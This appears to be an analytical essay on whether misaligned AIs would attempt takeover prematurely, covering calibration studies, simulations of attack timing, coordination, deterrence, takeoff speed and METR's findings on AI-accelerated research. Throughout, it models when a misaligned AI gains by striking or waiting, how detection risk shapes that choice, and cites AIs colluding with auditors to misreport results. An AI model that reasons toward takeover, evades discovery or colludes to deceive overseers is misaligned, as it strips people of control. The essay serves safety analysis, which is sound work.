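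In the third experiment, the models worked on longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that had already finished. One of Google's Gemini models estimated its chance of having succeeded at 77% on average, but its real success rate was 22%. An overconfident AI might continue with a failing plan when it should abandon it.

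Overconfidence can make an AI strike early if it inflates the AI's estimate of $p$ by a larger factor than its estimate of $q$. Doubling both estimates wouldn't change its choice between acting and waiting. But no chance can exceed 100%, so an AI that greatly overestimates its present chance sees little room for improvement. Suppose the AI in the first example believes it has a 60% chance now and would have a 95% chance in two years. At a 30% yearly risk, it compares 0.60 with $0.49 \times 0.95 = 0.47$ and strikes immediately, even though its true chance is 20%.

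These results come from programming tasks and from models released by late 2025. Systems that now match the best human forecasters on public events may also judge themselves more accurately. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly. They suggest repeating the tests on tasks where a model tries to get past a monitor, which would test something closer to the judgement a takeover requires.

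### The most overconfident goes first

If many misaligned AIs exist, the worst judgement among them matters more than the average. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that the first attempt would probably come from an AI that had badly underestimated the difficulty. The name comes from a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning the attack, and gets the whole team killed.

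titotal illustrates the argument with simulations and stresses that they are not predictions. In the first, a thousand AIs are secretly preparing to take over. Each needs ten years to gather enough resources for, say, an 80% chance of victory. None of them knows this, so each makes its own estimate, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most of the AIs are roughly right. But the one with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, and in none of the runs does the first attack come anywhere near year ten.

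With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years, which is still almost always too early. With three, the first attack has a reasonable chance of coming on time, but titotal doubts there will be so few, especially if successive versions of a model count as separate AIs.

titotal then had developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation time an AI really needed fell from ten years for the first release to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the AI responsible had typically struck 7.6 years too soon. The better AIs arrived too late to prevent this.

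In one version, titotal spread the releases over fifty years and let the required preparation time fall from 100 years to one, while the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates fell from ten years to 0.1. The first attack then came from one of the last and best AIs. The last AI is ready about 51 years after the start, so the first AI would attack before it only by underestimating the required time by 49 years, nearly five standard deviations. When titotal reduced the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, an error of 19 years was enough, and the first attack was premature again. Early failures are therefore least likely if takeover is so hard at first that even an overconfident AI expects to need decades, and then quickly becomes much easier.

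The simulations leave out two important possibilities. The AIs choose an attack date at the beginning and never revise it, whereas a real AI might notice in year three that it had far fewer resources than it expected and change the date. A premature attack could also succeed. An AI that attacks in year four has less than the 80% chance of success it wanted, but titotal doesn't specify how much less. If the chance were still 40%, the first attack would often end in a successful takeover instead of serving as a warning.

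### Systems that err alike

titotal's thousand AIs also make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, drew a relevant distinction in a post that *Homogeneity* quotes. He calls a takeoff homogeneous if it involves one AI or many copies of it, and heterogeneous if it involves many AIs that developers trained in very different ways. Copies of one AI would probably misjudge a takeover in much the same way.

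Suppose each AI's error has one part that all thousand AIs share and another that is its own. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors is 0.9, the shared part accounts for 90% of the variance. Only the AIs' own errors can make one more optimistic than the rest, and these have a standard deviation of just $2\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.63 years. The lowest of a thousand independent draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected date of the first attack is

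$$10 - 2 \times \sqrt{0.1} \times 3.24 \approx 8 \text{ years}$$

With independent errors, the same calculation gives about 3.5 years. This is slightly earlier than titotal's most common result because a few runs produce very early attacks. The table also shows how often the first attack would come in year ten or later, when the attacking AI would actually be ready.

| Number of AIs | Average first attack, independent errors | Chance it is not premature | Average first attack, correlation of 0.9 | Chance it is not premature |
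|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 9.0 years | 31% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 9.5 years | 39% |

Correlation makes a premature first attack less likely, but even at a correlation of 0.9, the first of a thousand AIs to attack does so too early about six times out of seven. It is typically early by much less, however, so it would be closer to ready. The AIs' chosen dates also span about four years instead of thirteen, so people would have less time to respond to the first failure before other AIs acted.

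A correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the best available measurement is hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Errors from each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and Spiro concludes from the comparison that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

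Spiro's measure of error inflates the correlation because he subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing might guess independently, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than the one Spiro found. His figure therefore can't show how much of the models' agreement comes from similar flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions the analyst includes. Difficult questions, for example, are difficult for many models at once.

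Nobody seems to have measured how often different AIs make the same mistakes about their own abilities. But every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, which suggests that the shared part of the error may be optimistic. AIs with similar errors produce fewer early outliers, but shared optimism can make them all attack too early. If all thousand AIs in the correlated example underestimated the preparation time by a further three years, the first attack would come at about five years instead of eight.

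### Caution and coordination

An AI that knew its estimate was uncertain could compensate by waiting longer. titotal accepts that some AIs might wait until they were 99.999% certain of victory, but an early attempt requires only one that doesn't. An AI that cared only about an enormous prize might act on a one-in-a-million chance of winning it. titotal doubts that such fanatical AIs are likely, but thinks milder versions of the same reasoning could appear in many kinds of AI. The first attack would come from whichever AI was both optimistic about its chances and willing to gamble.

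The tests by Barkan and colleagues give some support to the idea of a cautious AI. Many of the larger models became much less willing to accept contracts after failures, even though their stated confidence fell only a little. They were overconfident, but their aversion to risk partly made up for it.

Waiting is also risky, because an AI may be discovered or replaced before it acts. Each of titotal's thousand independent AIs would have to add about six and a half years to its estimate for the first attack to come, on average, at the right time. An AI's chance of surviving those extra years would be only about 10% if its yearly risk of discovery or replacement were 30%, but 88% if the yearly risk were 2%. The argument that misaligned AIs will wait for near certainty is therefore much stronger if people barely monitor them and rarely replace them.

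A misaligned AI may lose nothing by being replaced if its successor shares its goals. Suppose 20 points of the 30% yearly risk in the first example come from replacement and 10 from discovery. If every successor would pursue the same goals, only discovery counts as a loss, and the value of waiting two years rises from 0.44 to $0.9^2 \times 0.9 = 0.73$. This is one reason to expect fewer early attempts in a homogeneous takeoff, since copies of one AI would have less reason to race each other and could all wait for the best moment.

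titotal doubts that AIs would coordinate well. Thousands of AIs from very different training runs would have different goals, and even if 90% of them were perfectly rational, the other 10% might ruin the trust that cooperation requires. AIs that banded together to restrain reckless ones would also give people something to detect, and any member could gain a lot by betraying the rest. These are good reasons to expect trouble among AIs from different sources, but they apply much less to copies of one system. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter, since all its agents came from one company.

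A failed attempt could also prompt other AIs to act. If it led companies to search all their systems, a hidden AI's yearly risk of discovery might rise from 30% to 80%. In the first example, that increase is enough to make an AI with a 20% chance of success strike immediately. In a story by titotal, an AI that is supposed to be building a car factory is caught building a secret biological laboratory in the basement. Several dozen other AIs then rebel at once because they fear exposure. People stop them all, but dozens of people die.

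If several AIs attack at once, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how their individual chances are related. If ten AIs each have an independent 20% chance, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. If the same defences would stop all of them or none, the chance is 20%. The attacks could also interfere with one another, or help one another by distracting the defenders. A premature attack therefore gives people a warning, but it may also set off other attacks and put people in more danger than they have faced before.

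### What people would learn from a failure

A warning shot helps only if people respond to it. titotal notes that some writers reserve the term for a global catastrophe and thinks they underestimate how strongly people react to new and frightening threats. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident helped slow the growth of nuclear power. An AI that deliberately killed people might provoke a similar reaction long before any AI could take over the world.

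Weak attempts could also make people complacent. The AI that is worst at judging its chances is probably also bad at carrying out an attack, and people might conclude from its laughable failure that AI is harmless. titotal agrees this could happen if there are only a few misaligned AIs, but can't see how people would fail to understand what was happening if attacks kept coming and each was stronger than the last.

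This may be too optimistic about companies and governments, which have to recognise a series of attacks before they can respond to it. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face but did not prevent it. More capable AIs might also fail in ways that are harder to notice. If an AI tried to open a bank account, met an obstacle and quietly stopped, it would learn something about its surroundings, probably without people learning anything from the attempt.

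People would also get warnings from other sources. titotal expects criminals and ambitious politicians to use AI to rob banks or seize small countries before anyone can use it to seize the world, because these goals are easier and more people want them. Even an AI with good intentions could cause a disaster by mistake, for example if a military drone mistook paintball players for soldiers. Such events might turn the public against AI, but people would learn little from them about recognising an AI that hides its goals, since the usual response to a drone that misidentifies people, for example, is to improve its identification.

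The absence of any attempt is some evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on how likely misaligned AIs are to reveal themselves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading AIs are misaligned, and a 60% chance that misaligned AIs would by now have made a visible failed attempt. If no attempt has occurred, the probability of misalignment drops to about 29%. If misaligned AIs would have revealed themselves only 15% of the time, because they judge their chances well or are all willing to wait, it drops only to 46%.

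Yudkowsky's claim that people get only one "first critical try" holds even if early attempts fail, because, as Harms argued, defeating weak AIs gives nobody experience of one strong enough to win. There may also be no early failures, since an AI could learn to hide its aims and to judge whether it was ready before it became able to take over. The first serious attempt could then succeed even if AI had improved quite steadily.

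titotal mostly hopes that the critical test never takes place. People would use each failed attack to build support for strict controls, until they either learned to make AI safe or banned the dangerous kind. titotal imagines that GPT-10 might have been a perfect world conqueror, but nobody ever builds it because GPT-8 rebels too early and gets the company shut down. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, whose claim is about what happens once people do build such an AI. The two disagree mainly about whether a failure would make people stop.

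That makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose again that three successive systems have a 5%, 30% and 90% chance of taking over, and that each tries once. If people carry on developing AI after every failure, the chance that at least one system succeeds is about 93%. If each failure has an independent 50% chance of stopping development for good, the chance is 34%. If only the third system tries, it is 90%. Early failures therefore protect people mainly by changing what people build next.

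titotal adds that people who expect a superintelligence to win should still prepare for weaker attackers. A takeover by an AI that ordinary precautions could have stopped would be just as permanent. Many of those precautions would also raise the risk of discovery, which tends to bring attempts forward to a time when AIs are weaker.

### Making an attempt not worthwhile

People could also try to change the AI's decision by making failure worse for it or the status quo better. If failure costs the AI $c$ instead of leaving it with nothing, it prefers an attempt to the status quo only when

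$$p - (1-p)\,c > u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{u+c}{1+c}$$

For an AI with $u$ near zero, a penalty half as large as the prize raises the required chance of success from almost zero to one in three. But it is hard to threaten an AI that already expects its developer to delete it. It might be easier to raise $u$ by giving the AI some of what it wants in return for good behaviour. In the first example, an AI that valued the status quo at 0.5 would have no reason to strike now, with a 20% chance of success, but it would have a reason two years later, when its chance reached 90%. Such a deal delays an attempt, and protects people for longer only if they use the delay to lower the AI's chances.

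In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, examines how far incentives could restrain an AI that cares nothing for people. The paper begins with an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from people or steal it. The AI gains most if it steals and goes unpunished, but it does better by buying than by stealing and being punished. It therefore buys if it expects people to punish theft, and people will do so if punishing the theft leaves them better off than letting it pass.

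People would certainly want to punish an attempted takeover, so the threat of punishment is credible if they can carry it out. Thompson also considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish. If several such AIs rule different areas and people can move between them, each has reason to take less so that its population does not leave. If a single AI rules everyone, it may still prefer a steady tax to taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

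Let $S_a$ be what the AI gains by taking everything now, $s_a$ what it gets in each later period if it does so, and $T_a$ what it gets in each period from a tax. If it values income in the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of income in this one, it prefers the tax when

$$\delta\,(S_a - s_a) \geq S_a - T_a$$

For example, suppose a victorious AI can either take 100 units this year and 5 in every later year, or tax people 20 units a year. It chooses the tax if $\delta$, the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it doesn't age and can keep backups of itself. But an AI that faces a 30% yearly risk of replacement by a rival with different goals has little reason to set $\delta$ above 0.7, and at that value it takes the 100 units. The risk of replacement that leads an AI to attack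 prematurely therefore also makes it more destructive if it wins.

Thompson argues that even an AI with no long-term interest in people might not rob them, because they could refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI would then have to pay in advance for anything extra. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted.

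This conclusion depends on the AI wanting what people produce. If robots could use the same land and energy to make 25 units a year, the AI would get more by taking everything than by collecting the tax, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything might leave some work to them so it could spend its own effort on harder problems. That is a good reason to trade with people, but it may not protect them if the land and energy that keep them alive are worth more to the AI than their work. He also suggests that if the AI didn't need people's work, they could pay it to limit the harm it caused, but only if they still had something it wanted and couldn't take.

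Thompson's argument is also mostly about whether people would survive a takeover. An AI that taxes humanity forever has taken control of the world against human wishes, even if it rules carefully. Only the first part of his analysis, where people can still punish theft, gives the AI a reason not to attempt a takeover. In the rest, he claims that a successful takeover might not kill everyone. An AI does have reason to keep people alive and working for as long as it depends on them for chips and electricity.

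Some alignment researchers, including Carlsmith, have suggested that AIs with only short-term goals would be less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that such goals could instead encourage a powerful AI to take everything immediately. Which effect matters more probably depends on how long a takeover takes. An AI that cares only about this week has no reason to begin a ten-year plan, but if it could seize what it wanted within the week, it would not hold back for the sake of later years.

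## What failure and delay imply for takeoff speed

Critics who expect takeover attempts to fail sometimes conclude that takeoff will be slow. This runs together three claims:

- Failed experiments slow the growth of AI's capabilities.
- Failed steps slow a takeover once an AI is capable enough to attempt one.
- Failed takeover attempts alarm people, who then slow down both AI development and any further attempts.

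The time an AI would need to build factories or recruit helpers is no reason to expect AI itself to improve slowly, except where that improvement depends on similar physical work, such as building more chip plants.

### Failed experiments in AI research

The claim that failed experiments slow capability growth is the weakest of the three. Most ideas in AI research fail, and AI has improved quickly anyway. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, and The Decoder reports that most of the work went into ideas that failed. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of work, though it called this estimate very uncertain.

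An AI company can run many experiments at once, so luck averages out. Suppose it runs 1,000 a month and each has an independent 5% chance of producing an improvement. It would average 50 improvements a month, and get between about 36 and 64 in 19 months out of 20. A lower success rate would slow the research, but any measured rate of progress already includes the failures. If AI improved by a certain amount last year while 95% of experiments failed, that failure rate is no reason to expect less improvement next year.

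Luck matters more when a company gets only a few tries, as with the large training runs that produce its finished models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Progress might also depend on a rare breakthrough. If such breakthroughs come at random, once every five years on average, the next one might take ten years, but it also has an 18% chance of coming within a year. This kind of luck makes the date harder to predict without making it later on average.

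Failed experiments also rarely provoke opposition. When an ordinary experiment fails at an AI company, the researchers try something else, whereas a failed step in a takeover can end the whole attempt.

### What people do after a failure

Failed takeover attempts could greatly slow AI development, but only if people decide to slow it. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents misbehaved, then resumed within weeks. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

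People also slow AI for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A failed attempt could even speed up AI development, for example by convincing a government that it had to build stronger systems before a rival did. Several small disasters might damage the institutions needed to impose controls. A company might also correct each visible failure without fixing its cause. It would then see fewer failures, while its AI systems became more capable but no better aligned.

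How well people respond probably depends on how fast events move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining a century of history squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

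### Whether early failures have time to happen

Let $W$ be the time between the first AI willing to attempt a takeover and the first one able to win reliably. Suppose that failed attempts come at random during this window, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The expected number of failures is $\lambda W$, and the chance of seeing none is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda W}$$

The table uses an assumed rate of two failures a year. Its last column gives the chance that at least one failure comes early enough for people to respond, if they need three months to do so.

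| Length of the window | Expected failures | Chance of none | Chance of one with at least three months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 0.25% | 99.6% |
| 1 year | 2 | 14% | 78% |
| 6 months | 1 | 37% | 39% |
| 1 month | 0.17 | 85% | 0% |

With a three-year window, people almost certainly get a warning they can use. With a one-month window, they probably get no warning, and any warning comes too late. The argument that early failures will alert people therefore presupposes a takeoff slow enough for the failures to occur. Anyone who uses it to prove that takeoff will be slow is arguing in a circle. (titotal's simulations of premature attacks have the same limit, since they build in years of preparation.)

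Failures can still prolong a takeoff that is already slow. Suppose people pause development for three months after each failure, and no AI makes another attempt during the pause. A three-year window then lasts four and a half years on average. A one-month window lasts an extra two weeks on average, but 85% of the time it isn't extended.

The number of attempts may depend on how many generations of AI are built rather than how many years pass. If each new generation makes one or two attempts, a faster takeoff would contain just as many failures in less time. Six failures in a month would be hard to miss, but people would have about five days to react to each before the next one.

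An actual failed attempt would be some evidence that takeoff is slow. Suppose someone thinks a three-year window and a one-month window are equally likely, and that a failure is almost certain in the long window but has a 15% chance in the short one. Seeing a failure should raise their probability for the long window from 50% to about 87%. Predicting a failure gives them no reason to change their estimate.

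### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky developed this argument in the 2000s. He also appeals to evolution, arguing that fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape ancestors gave humans abilities far beyond those of chimpanzees, such as travelling to the Moon. He infers that AI might cross a similar threshold with little warning.

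Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so apes were much worse at it than they could easily have been. AI companies, however, deliberately improve the most useful skills at every stage. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, people will probably already be using a slightly worse one that changes it a great deal.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He defined it in 2018 as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while at today's rate of around 3%, output takes more than twenty years to double.

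Yudkowsky and Christiano did record one prediction on which they differed. In 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, but it is weak evidence about takeoff as a whole, because a single skill can improve suddenly while most others improve gradually.

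A slow takeoff is not clearly safer, even though it leaves more time for warnings. If one project builds an aligned superintelligence very quickly, that AI only has to stop people from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, aligned systems may have to compete for years with misaligned ones that many companies have deployed, and whatever limits keep the aligned systems safe may put them at a disadvantage.

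### A slow takeoff with a single winner

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, when rivals would have more time to catch up. If AI makes technology advance a hundred times faster than it does now, a project with a one-year lead would be as far ahead as a country with a hundred-year lead today.

One objection is that the same AI would speed up everyone. If the whole economy ran a hundred times faster, gaining a one-year lead would be as hard as gaining a hundred-year lead is now. AI would probably still increase the leader's advantage, though by less than if it sped up the leader alone, because research may speed up more than the spread of technology. Suppose rivals now take five years to copy a new technology, and AI makes research ten times faster but copying only twice as fast. Copying then takes two and a half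 years, during which the leader makes 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

A leader might also struggle to keep its discoveries secret. Employees change jobs, spies steal designs, and a company that refuses to sell its best AI loses the revenue it needs for more chips. But companies can already keep a good deal secret. When METR investigated AI research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may be good for safety, but it also slows the copying that the objection to Kokotajlo relies on.

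Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. A small lead might grow if the leader could turn it into money and chips faster than its rivals could, and even a large one might be useless against an opponent with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's argument shows that a slow takeoff does not rule out a single winner, but not that one is likely.

### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI making an attempt that could fail. In a scenario Christiano described in 2019, companies and governments give AI systems targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. The systems get better at meeting these targets, whether or not the results are what people wanted. The police, for example, might come to rely on software that is very good at discouraging complaints. Some people see what is happening, but the systems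 are profitable and gain control without a clear turning point.

In another of his stories, people do catch the problems. A factory's AI and its AI auditor collude to report an excellent quarter, and the owners respond by adding more checks. Each fix works for a while, but it leaves in place the systems whose deceptions are hardest to detect.

An AI's bad luck offers people little protection against this kind of takeover. An AI company that loses one contract can bid for the next, and only the total it wins matters. The window model doesn't involve separate attempts either. People could still reverse course for years, but nothing forces them to notice when they no longer can. Suppose a country stops training engineers who can run its power grid without AI, and 15% of those remaining retire each year. Of 1,000 engineers, about 200 remain after ten years and 39 after twenty. The country could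 probably take back control of its grid in the tenth year with some effort, but by the twentieth it might have to train almost everyone again, perhaps with the AI as the only teacher.

A scenario in which a misaligned AI succeeds during a slow takeoff has to explain why people are unwilling or unable to respond as the trouble mounts for years. In a fast takeoff, they would have no time to respond. Competition might explain it, since a company or country that gave up useful AI would fall behind. Critics can reasonably doubt that competition would remain so strong after repeated disasters. The scenario is most convincing if there are few disasters and most people's lives improve.

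Researchers have taken slow loss of control about as seriously as the sudden kind. In a survey published in 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the respondents gave an 18% probability to the scenario with measurable targets and 16% to the classic story of one AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent.

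### How strong the feedback loop is

Whether takeoff will be fast depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

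The first term compares how fast algorithms improve ($g_A$) with how fast research effort grows ($g_R$). Both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much AI's capabilities rise as algorithms improve. The paper estimates it at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

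Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that term, so they estimate it roughly. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive when the company's best models were about 16 points above those of early 2025. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, this comes to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes it more likely that the loops are currently too weak. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

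An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls only by about half, because the other process still needs as much as before. AI might also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI working on an algorithm to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent NanoGPT record, they made only small contributions.

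### What METR found at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal benchmark scores and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

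The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve faster than on messier work. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

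Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the automation of research is a plausible cause of the speedup. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues from the November findings that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

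Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves. AI improves through better software and more training compute. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in the simple model she uses, tripling the pace of software progress without extra compute for experiments takes nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find over time, so she guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten.

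Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls about its best internal model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's own range for the required increase is four to nine before she allows for improvements getting harder to find, and because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

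The staff's answers also don't show that the loop sustains itself. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point only if the newer model were at most about five points better. Even if it were, the staff were describing their own tasks, and the productivity of research as a whole probably rises by less.

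The doubled pace of research may reflect a one-time boost from AI, after which progress continues at the new rate. Or each improvement may speed up the next, in which case the naive extrapolation in Cotra's essay leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which is happening, though METR's finding that AI's share of the acceleration has grown is some evidence for compounding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

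Faster progress also shortens the window for early failures. Suppose $W$ would have been three years at the old pace. At twice that pace it lasts 18 months, and an assumed rate of two failures a year gives three expected failures and a 5% chance of none. If the pace doubles again, it lasts nine months, and the chance of no failures rises to 22%. If the assumed rate is about right, a warning is still likely at these speeds, but people have far less time to act on it.

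### Practice in the real world

Faster AI research may not lead quickly to an AI that is good at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet contains plenty of finished code, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because much of the missing information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until someone tries to sell them something. If he is right, an AI improving itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at benchmarks.

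If Reed is right, AI has to spend years working in the ordinary economy before it becomes generally superintelligent. The window would be longer, and more failures would happen where outsiders could see them. But an AI might not need general superintelligence to begin a takeover. It can practise hacking on computers as many times as it needs, and in text conversations AI already persuades people better than professional canvassers do. Reed's argument applies more strongly to running factories, supply chains and power stations without people. An AI would have to learn to do this before it could survive without humans, so the need for experience would delay the end of a takeover more than its beginning.
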